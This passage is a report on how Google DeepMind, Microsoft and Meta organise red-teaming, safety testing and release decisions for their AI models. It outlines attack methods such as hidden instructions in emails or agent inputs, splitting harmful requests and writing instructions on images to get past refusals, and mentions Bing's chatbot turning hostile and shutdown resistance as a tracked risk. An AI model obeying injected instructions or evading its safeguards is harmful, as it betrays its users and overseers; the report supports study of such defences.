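Google changed DeepMind's leadership first. On August 5, 2026, Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis, who had run DeepMind since he co-founded it, was giving up its daily management. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over DeepMind and reports to Pichai. His responsibilities include frontier research, developing the Gemini models, and the Gemini app, Google's best-known product based on those models.

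He inherited a division under pressure. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule and several leading researchers had left for competitors, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Some employees had also publicly resigned over an agreement to let the Pentagon use Google's technology. Nolan's Fortune article about DeepMind, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026), was similarly bleak.

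Later that month, Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team, roughly 90 people, to global affairs. She had seen the internal email announcing the move, according to *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026). The Journal had also seen discussions on an internal message board, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

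The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. Staff told managers that the move would make their research less independent. They expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to know what to test for. Some asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

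Google denied that the change would affect its safety work. It told the Journal that many teams across the company work on AI safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". This may be true, but it does not address the staff's worry about their distance from Gemini's developers. Pichai had moved people into DeepMind in 2024 because he wanted them near the developers, and the statement quoted in these accounts does not explain why that had become less important.

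Google could have made a better case for the move. If the responsibility team had stayed in DeepMind, it would have ultimately reported to the executive responsible for releasing Gemini after August 5. In global affairs it reports to someone else, which may make it more independent of the people who build the models but less independent of the people who defend Google to governments. A biosecurity tester whose results could come up in a hearing has some reason to worry about both groups.

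### Who moved, and who stayed

The press accounts clearly place only one group of red-teamers, the weapons testers, in the team that moved. The staff who studied chatbots' psychological effects also moved, but much of their work is closer to social science than to red-teaming. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) mentions a concern that the team would be less able to identify cybersecurity threats in new models, which suggests that it did some cybersecurity testing too.

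At least some research groups stayed in DeepMind, since staff had asked to join them. These groups probably include the researchers who work on misalignment, because neither Blueprint for Free Speech nor Drecksler attributes that subject to the team that moved. If so, Google now splits the tests in its safety framework between two divisions, with global affairs testing for weapons risks and DeepMind testing for misalignment. The AI Red Team and CART were already outside DeepMind, and the reports mention no change to them.

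These accounts date from the last days of August. They give a headcount and an early September date for the planned transfer, but they don't confirm that it happened. Google very probably went ahead, since it had already told the staff, turned down their requests to stay and defended the decision publicly. The move would put Google's weapons testers on the policy side of the company, much as Anthropic has its Frontier Red Team in a public-facing institute.

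### Who approves a release

The Responsibility and Safety Council was DeepMind's main internal review body for years. In April 2025, DeepMind identified the council's co-chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior executive for responsibility. According to that year's Gemini model cards, the council reviewed test results and made release decisions.

Google's broader descriptions of the process were vaguer. The *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) says that executives with expertise in responsible AI assess test results, safeguards and risks before they make a launch decision. A year later, Google wrote that DeepMind's "Launch Review forum" approves model releases, while other forums and central risk reviews deal with the products built on the models. The Launch Review forum may have replaced the council, may take advice from it, or could even be much the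 same people under another name.

The AGI Futures Council includes senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. It makes recommendations on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, but it doesn't approve launches.

The April 2026 version of Google's safety framework also no longer lists any councils that might approve a response plan. The February 2025 version listed three (Google DeepMind, 2025).

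| | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust & Compliance Council | "The appropriate governance function" |
| What needs approval at a critical level | General release | Any release outside Google, and high-risk internal use of models that can speed up AI research |
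| Weapons threshold | Significant help that substantially increases a poorly resourced person's ability to cause mass casualties | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Threshold for help with major cyberattacks | Cuts the cost or resources needed by a factor of ten or more | Enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| If safeguards are not good enough | Google may put release or further development on hold | Google aims to prevent release; no mention of halting development |
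| Weaker safeguards at other developers | Can justify lower security for the model's weights | Can also count in favor of release |

Some of these changes help red-teamers. The 2025 rule applied to "general availability", so as worded it let Google offer a public preview before anyone had approved the safety case. The 2026 rule covers every release outside the company. Google can skip the full capability assessment for small, low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, but the governance function must still accept the risk.

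Other changes make it harder for testers to show that a model has crossed a threshold. Testers can try to measure a tenfold change in the cost of a cyberattack, though it is difficult. "Expected harm at severe scale" depends on guesses about how many people would misuse the model and how well defenders would respond, so a manager can accept every test result and still conclude that the model is below the threshold. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

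*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organization GovAI, welcomes the new lower thresholds and stronger security. But it criticizes the governance section, which is only a few sentences long, for not specifying who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The commentary also notes that Google issued no press release for this version, unlike the earlier ones. Google DeepMind (2025) had announced the previous version in a blog post, to which it later added a note about the new thresholds.

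### Who decides after Hassabis

The August 2026 messages from Pichai and Hassabis don't mention the Launch Review forum or any of the councils. Hassabis gave up his operational duties and now advises, so he is unlikely to approve individual releases. It is unclear whether Ibrahim and King still chair the Responsibility and Safety Council.

Kavukcuoglu is the person most likely to have the final say at DeepMind, since the forum belongs to the division he runs. This is an inference from the organization chart. Google has not named him as the forum's chair, and the forum may well decide by consensus among several executives. Pichai could presumably overrule any of them.

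The transfer changes who can settle a dispute. Suppose the virologist in the invented case works for Google. Before September 2026, she and the engineers who built the model worked under the head of DeepMind, who could settle a dispute between them. Now their first shared manager is probably Pichai, the chief executive of the whole company. She can raise the result with her own managers without going through anyone responsible for Gemini's schedule. But if the forum isn't persuaded, those managers would have to take the matter to Pichai, and few disputes about 4 successful attacks in 50 will get that far.

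She also needs DeepMind's cooperation to see the model before release, and the framework does not guarantee the weapons testers a particular version of the model or a minimum number of days to test it.

### A missing report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet, but did not publish the usual safety report with it, Fortune (2025) reported two weeks later. Critics said this broke promises the company had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

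Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) was available by early May. In it, Google said that it publishes a detailed technical report once per model family, and that the next would come after the 2.5 models became generally available. Google evidently treated the spring release as a preview that did not yet need full documentation.

This doesn't show that Google skipped the tests. But Google plainly didn't require publication before launch, so for several weeks people were using a model whose test results outsiders could not check. Google labeled the model as unfinished, as it had with Bard two years earlier, and so could release it first and complete part of its usual process later. Google did better with Gemini 3, publishing the framework report in the month of the launch.

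### The three teams' power over a launch

The AI Red Team's findings have the least formal force, the first degree, because nobody has to act on them. The team writes up its attacks as narratives and shares them with the relevant staff, who use them to improve defenses and decide where to spend money. Fabian and Crisp list raising awareness and arguing for investment in security among the team's goals. In practice, a way to steal customers' emails would surely get attention quickly, and such a finding could affect whether a product meets the security criteria in Google's launch requirements. The team also tests products that are already in use. For those, the power to have a feature switched off would be more useful, but Google has not published a rule on that either.

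CART's findings reach the second degree. Executives have to weigh test results before a launch, and Trust and Safety's content tests are an obvious source of those results, but executives can still launch anyway. Google also requires some specific safeguards, such as a way to identify AI-generated images and sound, and a missing one could presumably hold up a product. But those requirements would apply whether or not a red team had found anything.

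The weapons testers have the strongest position of the three red teams, but only when a model reaches one of the framework's thresholds. Google may not release such a model until the governance function has accepted the remaining risk. This comes close to the third degree, but Google does not name the executive who can overrule a finding, whereas OpenAI names the chief executive or a designate and Anthropic names two officers. At Google, the virologist could convincingly explain her 4 successes to the right people and still not know who had decided that 4 was acceptable.

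The governance function may also consider what other companies have released. If a competitor's public model gives the same help with weaker safeguards, Google can argue that its own model adds little danger. At Anthropic, the board and trustees must approve a risk report that relies heavily on that argument, but Google's framework requires no extra approval.

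## Microsoft: a red team inside the security organization

Microsoft's central AI Red Team does most of the work that Google divides among three departments. Its testers attack AI products as hackers would and try to make them produce harmful content. They have also begun to examine dangerous abilities. The testers work independently of the people who build the products, but other staff measure the problems they find, fix them and decide whether to launch.

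### From fooling classifiers to testing chatbots

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed the team in 2018 from cybersecurity specialists. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025), written mostly by team members, the team began with ordinary security flaws and ways to fool the machine-learning models of the time, such as changing a file slightly so that a malware detector lets it through.

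Forough Poursabzi, who worked on AI ethics at Microsoft, was meanwhile leading researchers from around the company in a different kind of study, on whether generative AI could do harm through its own faults as well as through deliberate misuse. The two groups decided they would be stronger together and combined, according to Ray in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a July 2024 article on Microsoft's news site. The combined team added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, and its members spoke 17 languages between them.

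Siva Kumar told Ray that security and responsible AI are "different facets of the same coin". Someone who hides an instruction in an email can use it to make an AI assistant leak a file or insult its user, and a tester needs much the same skills to find either problem. Because the team is combined, a product group also deals with one set of testers instead of two.

It is harder to say when the team began testing for dangerous abilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe one study in which testers checked whether a language model could run a telephone scam. The testers got past its refusals, gave it advice on persuasion, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. Microsoft relies partly on outsiders to assess risks from biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company counts eight firms and government institutes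 that helped it assess such risks over the previous year, and ten more firms with general red-teaming expertise.

The team's workload has grown quickly. Bryan (2024), a member of the team, reported in slides for a conference talk that the team had doubled in size in a year, tested about 100 systems and made hundreds of findings. It carried out 67 operations in 2024, according to DIGIT, and more than 100 in 2025, according to Microsoft. An operation can cover more than one product, so these figures are a better measure of the team's activity than of how many products it tested.

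### The reporting line and the new security chief

The team almost certainly belongs to Microsoft's security organization, since security specialists founded it and it announces its work on the company's security blog. Siva Kumar still led it in the summer of 2026. The Microsoft Research podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* introduces Tori Westerhoff as one of the team's principal directors. Microsoft does not seem to have published the names of the managers above them.

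Hayete Gallot took over Microsoft's security organization in February 2026 and reports to the chief executive, Satya Nadella. On July 15 The Information reported that she was consolidating engineering teams, cutting back some traditional security products and developing more AI ones, with several hundred layoffs. Microsoft declined to comment, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s New Security Chief Replaces Top Execs to Force an AI Overhaul* (2026).

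PYMNTS's account of the overhaul does not mention the AI Red Team. The team still existed twelve days later, when Siva Kumar announced a new programme under its name. The team is probably in Gallot's organization. If so, there may be only a few managers between it and Nadella, and possibly none of them is responsible for releasing an AI model.

The security business has its own products to sell, however. Gallot's priorities include tools that scan code for flaws and tools that help companies monitor their AI agents, and red-teamers could help build both. There is no evidence that she has moved testers onto this work, but a team leader who wanted more people to test Microsoft's chatbots would have to compete with these products for staff.

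### The Office of Responsible AI

The AI Red Team is separate from the Office of Responsible AI, which writes Microsoft's internal AI rules and oversees how the company applies them. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists the red team among the groups that support this work, alongside the company's research division and the engineers who build testing tools.

The office has its own access to senior executives through the Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly under Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. The company also reports regularly to the board committee that handles environmental, social and public policy. A red-teamer's warning could therefore reach senior executives through the security managers or through the office.

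The office also uses red-team operations to help decide which new rules Microsoft needs. A finding that comes too late to change one product can still lead to a requirement for later products. This may be the team's most lasting influence.

### Product teams that test their own work

Most testing happens in the product groups. From July 2025 to June 2026, staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release. The central team runs just over 100 operations a year, so it cannot have attacked more than a small share of them, even if some operations covered several products.

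The division of labour varied between two recent products. Copilot Cowork is an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings on a user's behalf. The AI Red Team helped the reviewers identify Cowork's main risks, including hidden instructions in the material the agent reads. The product team then ran its own tests and added safeguards. Cowork now asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft offered it to a limited group in March 2026 and released it generally in June.

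Copilot Health answers medical questions and can draw on a user's health records. Microsoft says the team that built it also red-teamed it, and does not mention the AI Red Team. More than 250 clinicians, along with members of the public, also judged its answers. The builders may well have been the right people to test whether the chatbot asks a patient with calf pain about recent flights. But they also wanted to release it, and Microsoft's account does not show that independent red-teamers repeated their work.

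### What the team found in 100 products

The 2025 paper draws on more than 80 operations since 2021. Applications and features made up 45% of the products tested, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots 15%, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. About three-quarters of the products were therefore things Microsoft had built with a model, rather than models themselves.

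Bullwinkel and colleagues do not explain how the team chose these products, so the sample is a poor guide to how often Microsoft's AI products fail. If the team picks the riskiest products, as the company's rules suggest, it should find more problems than in a random selection.

Many of its successful attacks were simple. One model that could read images refused a harmful request in text but complied when testers wrote the instructions on top of a picture. In a video-processing application, an outdated piece of ordinary software let an attacker use a specially made file to reach the company's internal systems. A specialist in language models might never have looked for that flaw, which is a good reason to have experienced hackers on the team.

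Other problems involved no attacker. Testers asked an image generator for scenes with a boss and a secretary, without specifying anyone's sex, to see whom it would draw in each role. They also posed as users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. These tests require judgment about what a good answer looks like, and Bullwinkel and colleagues stress that automated tools cannot replace people here. The team still uses such tools, including its own open-source PyRIT, to try many more attacks than its staff could write by hand.

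The red team's job is to identify risks. According to Ray, a separate Responsible AI Measurement Team then works out how serious the problem is, and other groups deal with it. If the virologist from the invented case worked at Microsoft, she would show that splitting up a dangerous request gets past the filter. The measurement team would establish how often this works, and the engineers responsible for the model or the filter would change it.

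This arrangement helps because a striking example from a red team shows that a failure is possible but not how common it is. However, the people who found the problem can lose control of how the company describes it, and a measurement team that tests the wrong variations of an attack could make the failure look rare. The best protection is to bring the red team back after the fix. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend doing this in repeated rounds of breaking and fixing, a method Microsoft used on its small Phi-3 language models.

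### A promise to test, with a shifting scope

In 2023 Brad Smith committed Microsoft to independent red-teaming of every high-risk AI system before deployment. That October, in a submission to the British government's AI safety summit, Microsoft (2023) said it was setting up processes for its AI Red Team to test all generative AI products it classed as high-risk.

Microsoft's later descriptions differ slightly. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) says that experts independent of the product team test high-risk applications, but it does not identify them as the AI Red Team. In Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission to the OECD, the AI Red Team tests the "highest risk" systems and models. The 2026 report assigns the team "novel, high-impact" technologies. Microsoft may have meant the same thing each time, but "highest risk" could easily be a smaller group than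 "high-risk", and the change would suit a team with far more products to test than it can handle.

Microsoft employees now answer a short set of factual questions about a planned release, and an automated system uses the answers to assign requirements to it. Microsoft has added quality checks, but it does not say whether the answers also determine what the AI Red Team tests. If they do, a product team that misunderstands a question could miss an independent test without anyone having decided to skip it.

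The 2023 promise also covers only testing, so a product team meets it once independent testers have attacked the product, even if the attack succeeds. Other rules have to determine what happens after a successful attack.

### Sensitive uses

One of these rules requires a review of sensitive uses, which the Office of Responsible AI has run since 2019. The review applies if a system could seriously affect a person's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Examples include software that decides who gets health care first and cameras in public places that could discourage people from protesting.

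The office handled more than 450 of these cases in the year to June 2026. Nearly 30% involved systems Microsoft was building for particular customers, and more than 30% involved agents or other autonomous software.

The review starts from how people will use a product, so it catches dangers that a test of the model alone would miss. For example, a model that is harmless for drafting a newsletter may be dangerous for ranking patients. But Microsoft mostly describes the office's role as oversight and guidance for product teams. It does not publish how many proposals the office has rejected or whether a product group can appeal to someone higher up.

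### The Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft has a stricter rule for its most capable models, set out in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). It published the first version of the framework in February 2025 and revised it a year later. OpenAI's compliance document has the same name but is a separate policy.

Staff begin with public-style benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. They run these during training, after each main training stage, and before deployment. A model that scores high enough gets a deeper assessment, which includes red-teaming and attempts to draw out its full abilities with tools or extra training. Staff then rate its risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical.

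A model rated high or critical needs more safeguards and a second assessment. Microsoft may release it only if its rating with safeguards is low or medium, a condition much like the one OpenAI dropped in 2025. If Microsoft cannot reduce a risk enough, it promises to pause development and deployment.

For weapons, "medium" means that the model gives some help to an expert with a doctorate who is developing a known threat, and "high" means that it gives meaningful help to someone with a general scientific education. The virologist's attack still works 4 times in 50 after the fix, so staff must decide whether those 4 answers would meaningfully help a less qualified person. The framework allows the model's release only if they conclude that such a person would get stuck anyway.

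In the 2026 revision, Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks, but it is still working out how to test for them and what level of risk to accept. A red-teamer who found that a model resisted being shut down could therefore report a tracked risk, but not a rating that requires anyone to stop.

The framework is also limited to models that fall under certain frontier AI laws and models that Microsoft has retrained with more than a third of the computing power used to make the original. Microsoft describes the framework as governing the development of its own frontier models. An OpenAI model that Microsoft sells with few changes therefore probably falls outside it, and Microsoft would have to handle any problem with that model through its ordinary product reviews.

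### Can the red team stop a launch?

None of these rules lets the AI Red Team block a release. Under the framework, the "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. They receive the ratings and a recommendation, which must include an argument that the risk is low or medium and that the benefits outweigh any remaining risk. They must also judge whether staff honestly tried to find out what the model can do.

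Microsoft does not name these officers. The most likely candidates are Smith and Scott, because they lead the council. Scott is also executive vice president of AI, so if the guess is right, one of the people judging a model's safety also has a strong interest in its success. The framework does not specify who writes the recommendation, and it gives the red team no right to attach a dissent.

The red team informs release decisions but does not make them. For ordinary products, a finding probably has the second degree of authority, meaning that reviewers consider it but the company may launch anyway. A finding that keeps a frontier model's rating at high comes closer to the third degree, because an executive who wanted to release that model would have to reject the rating or break the policy.

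The red team's place in the security organization may still give its findings some practical force. Microsoft has a standard scale for the severity of AI flaws, which now covers harmful content as well as security, and it requires all its products to follow a common security process. A product manager knows how to handle a severe security flaw, and will find it harder to ignore than a memo about a chatbot's tone. The case studies in the 2026 report describe added filters, approval steps and gradual releases, but no launch that a red-team finding stopped.

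Employees who disagree with a decision can report it anonymously, and Microsoft recently updated its whistleblowing process to cover concerns about AI. The framework is also subject to internal audit and board oversight. These checks could expose a launch that broke the rules, though perhaps only afterward.

### The board Microsoft shared with OpenAI

Microsoft once had another check on its launches, a joint Deployment Safety Board it set up in 2021 with OpenAI, whose models it was putting into its products. The companies agreed on levels of ability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in a product. Staff documented the risks and tests in detail for the board. Microsoft then ran a separate review of the finished product. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

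Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave The New York Times a less flattering account in June 2024. He said that Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that the board had not approved the test. He said the board learned of it from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

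Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said the company had investigated further and found that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He said the board had not reviewed these tests beforehand but had approved them later.

Both sides therefore agree on the main point, that Microsoft tested the model on the public before the board had reviewed it, but they may differ on how much the board did afterwards. In her 2025 book *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey adds that nobody had told OpenAI's own board about the missed approval, and its independent directors heard of it from an employee in a hallway.

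The reversal is the most worrying part of the story. If Shaw's first answer was an honest mistake, then more than a year later Microsoft's press office still did not know which model the company had tested on the public. A safety board can review only what people send it, and somebody at Microsoft apparently did not count a small experiment in one country as a deployment, much as Google treated Bard as an experiment.

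Earlier review might not have prevented the problems with Bing's chatbot. Specialists spent hundreds of hours probing it before it opened to users in February 2023, but it still became hostile or declared its love in some long conversations, and Microsoft responded by limiting their length. However, the Indian users had already complained to the company about this kind of behaviour, and a board that knew about the test could have asked for their complaints.

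It is unclear whether the board still exists, but it has probably stopped working, at least in its original form. The evidence is mostly its absence from company documents. Microsoft does not mention it in the 2026 framework or in the chapter on release decisions in that year's transparency report, and it is not one of the steps in OpenAI's 2025 launch procedure. The companies also now compete in building models, which makes a joint review of unreleased ones awkward.

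### Who tests Microsoft's own models

When most of its best models came from OpenAI, Microsoft could build on OpenAI's own testing. It has no such testing to build on for the MAI models it now develops itself. By September 2026 these included models for reasoning, code, images, speech and transcription, according to the page for Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026).

The fullest account of their testing concerns two image generators. The developers of MAI-Image-1 first tested it without filters and got some harmful pictures. They then switched on the filters, attacked the model again and added more detectors for the cases that got through. A separate child safety check found that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children, even though the prompt didn't ask for them. The developers made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block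 some innocent pictures.

For MAI-Image-2, staff manually reviewed more than 2,000 generated images and found only a few possibly harmful ones. Microsoft AI, the division that makes these models, had by then built its own system for finding safety flaws. Microsoft says this complements central testing, and that separate assessment teams reviewed the results at each release checkpoint. The model also went through central evaluations before customers could use it on Foundry, Microsoft's developer platform.

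This is a reasonable process, but the builders did much of the testing, and Microsoft does not say which parts, if any, the AI Red Team carried out. The same omission matters more for MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model. Its developers identified harmful content, cyber misuse and risks from agents as the main dangers. Microsoft gave it to selected customers first and opened a public preview in August 2026. Microsoft says its central testing includes "more capable general-purpose models", so the AI Red Team should have tested MAI-Thinking-1 and probably did, but the report does not confirm this.

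Governments may fill some of the gap. Microsoft has agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test its frontier models before deployment, as ITPro reported in *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Under the framework, experts independent of the model's developers decide whether to bring in outside testers. This is useful because a development team in a hurry would otherwise have a reason to skip outside testing.

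### The External Red Team Alliance

*Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) announced an External Red Team Alliance on July 27, 2026. The alliance funds research on AI safety and security at 18 university laboratories on six continents. It also includes a network of specialists who can join Microsoft's red-teaming when its own staff lack a language, regional background or technical skill.

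The gifts come without conditions, so researchers can study what they like and need not produce anything for a Microsoft product. They are also small, judging by the one amount a recipient has disclosed, the $25,000 that the University of Washington received (Pistorius, 2026). That would fund one researcher for only part of a year. The money may help a laboratory start a project or build a relationship with the company, but it does not buy Microsoft much extra testing.

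The network could matter more, because a team whose members speak 17 languages will still miss insults, scams and political rumours in hundreds of others, and few companies can keep a specialist in every kind of biological laboratory work. In September Microsoft described the network as still being built. It has not said how early these specialists will see a model, whether they may publish what they find, or whether anyone must respond to their findings before a launch. Unless Microsoft gives them more authority than its own red team has, their findings will go to the same measurement staff, product groups and executives as the red team's.

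## Meta: from a responsible-AI team to the division that builds the models

Unlike Microsoft, which keeps its central red team apart from the people who build its products, Meta had by April 2026 placed the team that red-teamed its frontier models in Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the division that builds them. Meta's rules required the head of MSL to approve each release. For years Meta also published the weights of its best models, so it could not recall a model if someone found a serious problem after release.

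### The end of the Responsible AI team

In November 2023 The Information reported, citing an internal post, that Meta was breaking up Responsible AI, a team set up in 2019 to look for problems in how the company trained its AI systems. Most of the staff went to the generative AI product group, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta did not dispute the moves, and a spokesperson said the company would keep investing in safe and responsible AI and the staff would continue to support that work across Meta.

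It is not clear that Responsible AI ever owned Meta's red-teaming. The best evidence of who did that work is in Meta's Llama papers, which describe the testers more by expertise than by department.

### Who attacked the Llama models

Meta used more than 350 people to red-team Llama 2, which it released in July 2023. They were a mix of employees, contract workers and outside vendors. Their fields included cybersecurity, election fraud, misinformation, law, policy, civil rights, creative writing and responsible AI. The Llama 2 paper does not break the number down by department or name a manager. The red-teaming seems to have been a large temporary effort, similar to the ones Microsoft and OpenAI organized for GPT-4.

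After each round of red-teaming, staff analyzed the successful attacks and used the data to fine-tune the model. For the smallest model, the number of successful prompts one tester could write in an hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. On average, each new version resisted about 90% of the prompts that had worked on the previous one.

Meta released three sizes of Llama 2 but held back a fourth, with 34 billion parameters, because it had not had enough time to red-team that model. Somebody at Meta evidently treated adequate testing as a condition of release, though the paper does not identify who.

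The Llama 3 paper, from July 2024, describes a red team of experts in cybersecurity, attacks on machine learning, responsible AI and "integrity" (Meta's name for work against abuse on its platforms), along with specialists in particular languages and markets. It doesn't give the team's size. The team's findings again went into safety training and new automated tests.

Meta also ran two studies of whether Llama 3 helped people plan or carry out attacks. In one, 62 employees, half of them experienced hackers, tried cyberattack exercises with and without the model. In the other, pairs of people spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Neither study found that Llama 3 helped significantly. By then Responsible AI no longer existed as a central team, but the testers still included people with expertise in responsible AI.

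### The move into Meta Superintelligence Labs

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) in June 2025 to bring the company's AI teams together. Urwin's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs* describes the four groups Meta created within it that August. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, led TBD Lab, which built the main language models. Rob Fergus led FAIR, the long-standing research laboratory. Nat Friedman led Products and Applied Research, and Aparna Ramani led infrastructure.

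None of the four has red-teaming in its name. Evidence for where the testers sit comes from Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, which covers the first model MSL released. The report credits two teams as its authors. The "MSL Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" is part of MSL, as its name shows. The AI Security Team has no such label and may belong to MSL or to Meta's wider security organization. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* also attributes the pre-release testing to MSL scientists.

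MSL therefore almost certainly owns the red-teaming of Meta's frontier models, and this placement is closest to safety research. The team's reporting line inside MSL is less certain, because Meta has not said which of the four groups it belonged to, if any. Meta has not published the team's size either. Without these details, it is impossible to tell whether the team lost members in October 2025, when Meta cut about 600 jobs at MSL. According to Urwin, those cuts affected every group except TBD Lab.

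In June 2026 Meta hired three founders and some other staff of Virtue AI, a start-up whose products included automated red-teaming. According to an internal post reported in Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, two of the founders, Bo Li and Dawn Song, would report to Friedman, and the third, Sanmi Koyejo, to Fergus. The post is good evidence of what Meta planned when it hired them, but not of what they have done since.

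If Friedman still ran products, Meta put two of its most senior specialists in attacking AI systems under the executive who turns its models into consumer products. It put the third in a research laboratory. In Axios's account, none of the three reports through the preparedness team. The hires could give Meta's product engineers better tools for testing agents without changing who assesses the risk of a new model. They could also leave the division with three groups that do some red-teaming and no one below the division's head who manages all three.

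One of those products, Muse, came out in September. It is a personal agent that can read a user's email, run programs and act without supervision. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026), a vice-president at MSL, writes that Meta fixed flaws found through trials by its own staff, red-teaming of the agent, and a private bug bounty. Sheasha does not say which team did the red-teaming. Meta opened the bounty to everyone at launch, offering up to $130,000 for hidden instructions that hijack one user's agent and up to $300,000 for other reports.

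The engineers also designed Muse assuming that some attacks would work. The agent runs in an isolated part of the user's cloud computer, never sees the real passwords, and must send everything through a checkpoint it cannot override. This makes red-teaming more useful in one respect, because testers can check both whether an attack succeeds and how much damage it does.

### What stayed with the central departments

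Meta has a separate risk organization that reviews new products and features across the company, originally with privacy as a main concern. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Some current and former employees feared that the people whose job was to think about how a product could go wrong would lose influence.

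Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. But the documents showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Both accounts could be right if Meta classed most AI safety questions as low-risk. In October 2025 the company cut staff in the risk organization, saying that automated reviews needed fewer people.

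Both reports concern ordinary product changes, which are far more numerous than frontier models, and neither shows that Meta automated the assessment of a frontier model. The cuts still matter to red-teamers at MSL, because the risk organization is one of the few groups outside the division that might question their managers' conclusions.

That outside check still exists on paper. Meta's current safety framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, mentions a mandatory company-wide risk review before any launch and an internal governance function that periodically reviews how teams manage risk. Meta does not say whether the staff who run the launch review could block a model that MSL wants to release, or how much of that review is now automated.

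For Muse Spark, the legal, policy, risk and compliance departments held regular discussions with the people running the assessment. Meta says this process ended with agreement on where to deploy the model and "sign-off" on its risk ratings. The wording doesn't make clear whether each department had to sign or only advised the executives who did. Policy staff also seem to retain some influence over what counts as a failure, since MSL turned the company's existing trust and safety guidelines into principles for training the model, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

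### From "a leadership team" to two officers

Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025, when Llama was still its main family of models, and replaced it in April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark. The 2025 column below is based on Meta (2025).

| | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
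| Who assesses | Experts from several departments; senior decision-makers approve the final judgment | Experts from several departments; the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign the threshold |
| Who approves release | "A leadership team" | The chief AI officer or the director; another passage requires the chief AI officer's approval |
| High threshold | The model significantly helps someone towards a catastrophic attack | The model could "substantially contribute" to such an attack or to a loss of control |
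| Result at High | No release until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | No release until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical threshold | The model would uniquely enable an attack, and Meta cannot reduce the risk | As before, or continued development could itself contribute to a catastrophe |
| Result at Critical | Development stops while Meta investigates and looks for safeguards | Development continues only if the risk is within acceptable levels |

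Meta renamed the results at the two upper thresholds. "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations", and "Stop development" became "Develop with Mitigations". The new names sound weaker, but the rules changed less than the names did. The old rules also allowed Meta to release a high-risk model once safeguards had reduced the risk, and to resume development once it had found adequate safeguards. The new text no longer includes an automatic pause while staff investigate a critical model, although Meta still promises not to continue until it has completed its assessments and tested the safeguards.

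The change in who decides is larger. An outsider can now identify the offices responsible for a rating, which was impossible when the decision belonged to "a leadership team". But the chief AI officer supervises the director, so the director is not an independent check on the chief AI officer. The framework is also inconsistent about the final step, approving a deployment. One passage lets either officer do it, while another requires the chief AI officer's approval. The second fits better with the rest of the document, which puts the chief AI officer in charge of the whole process.

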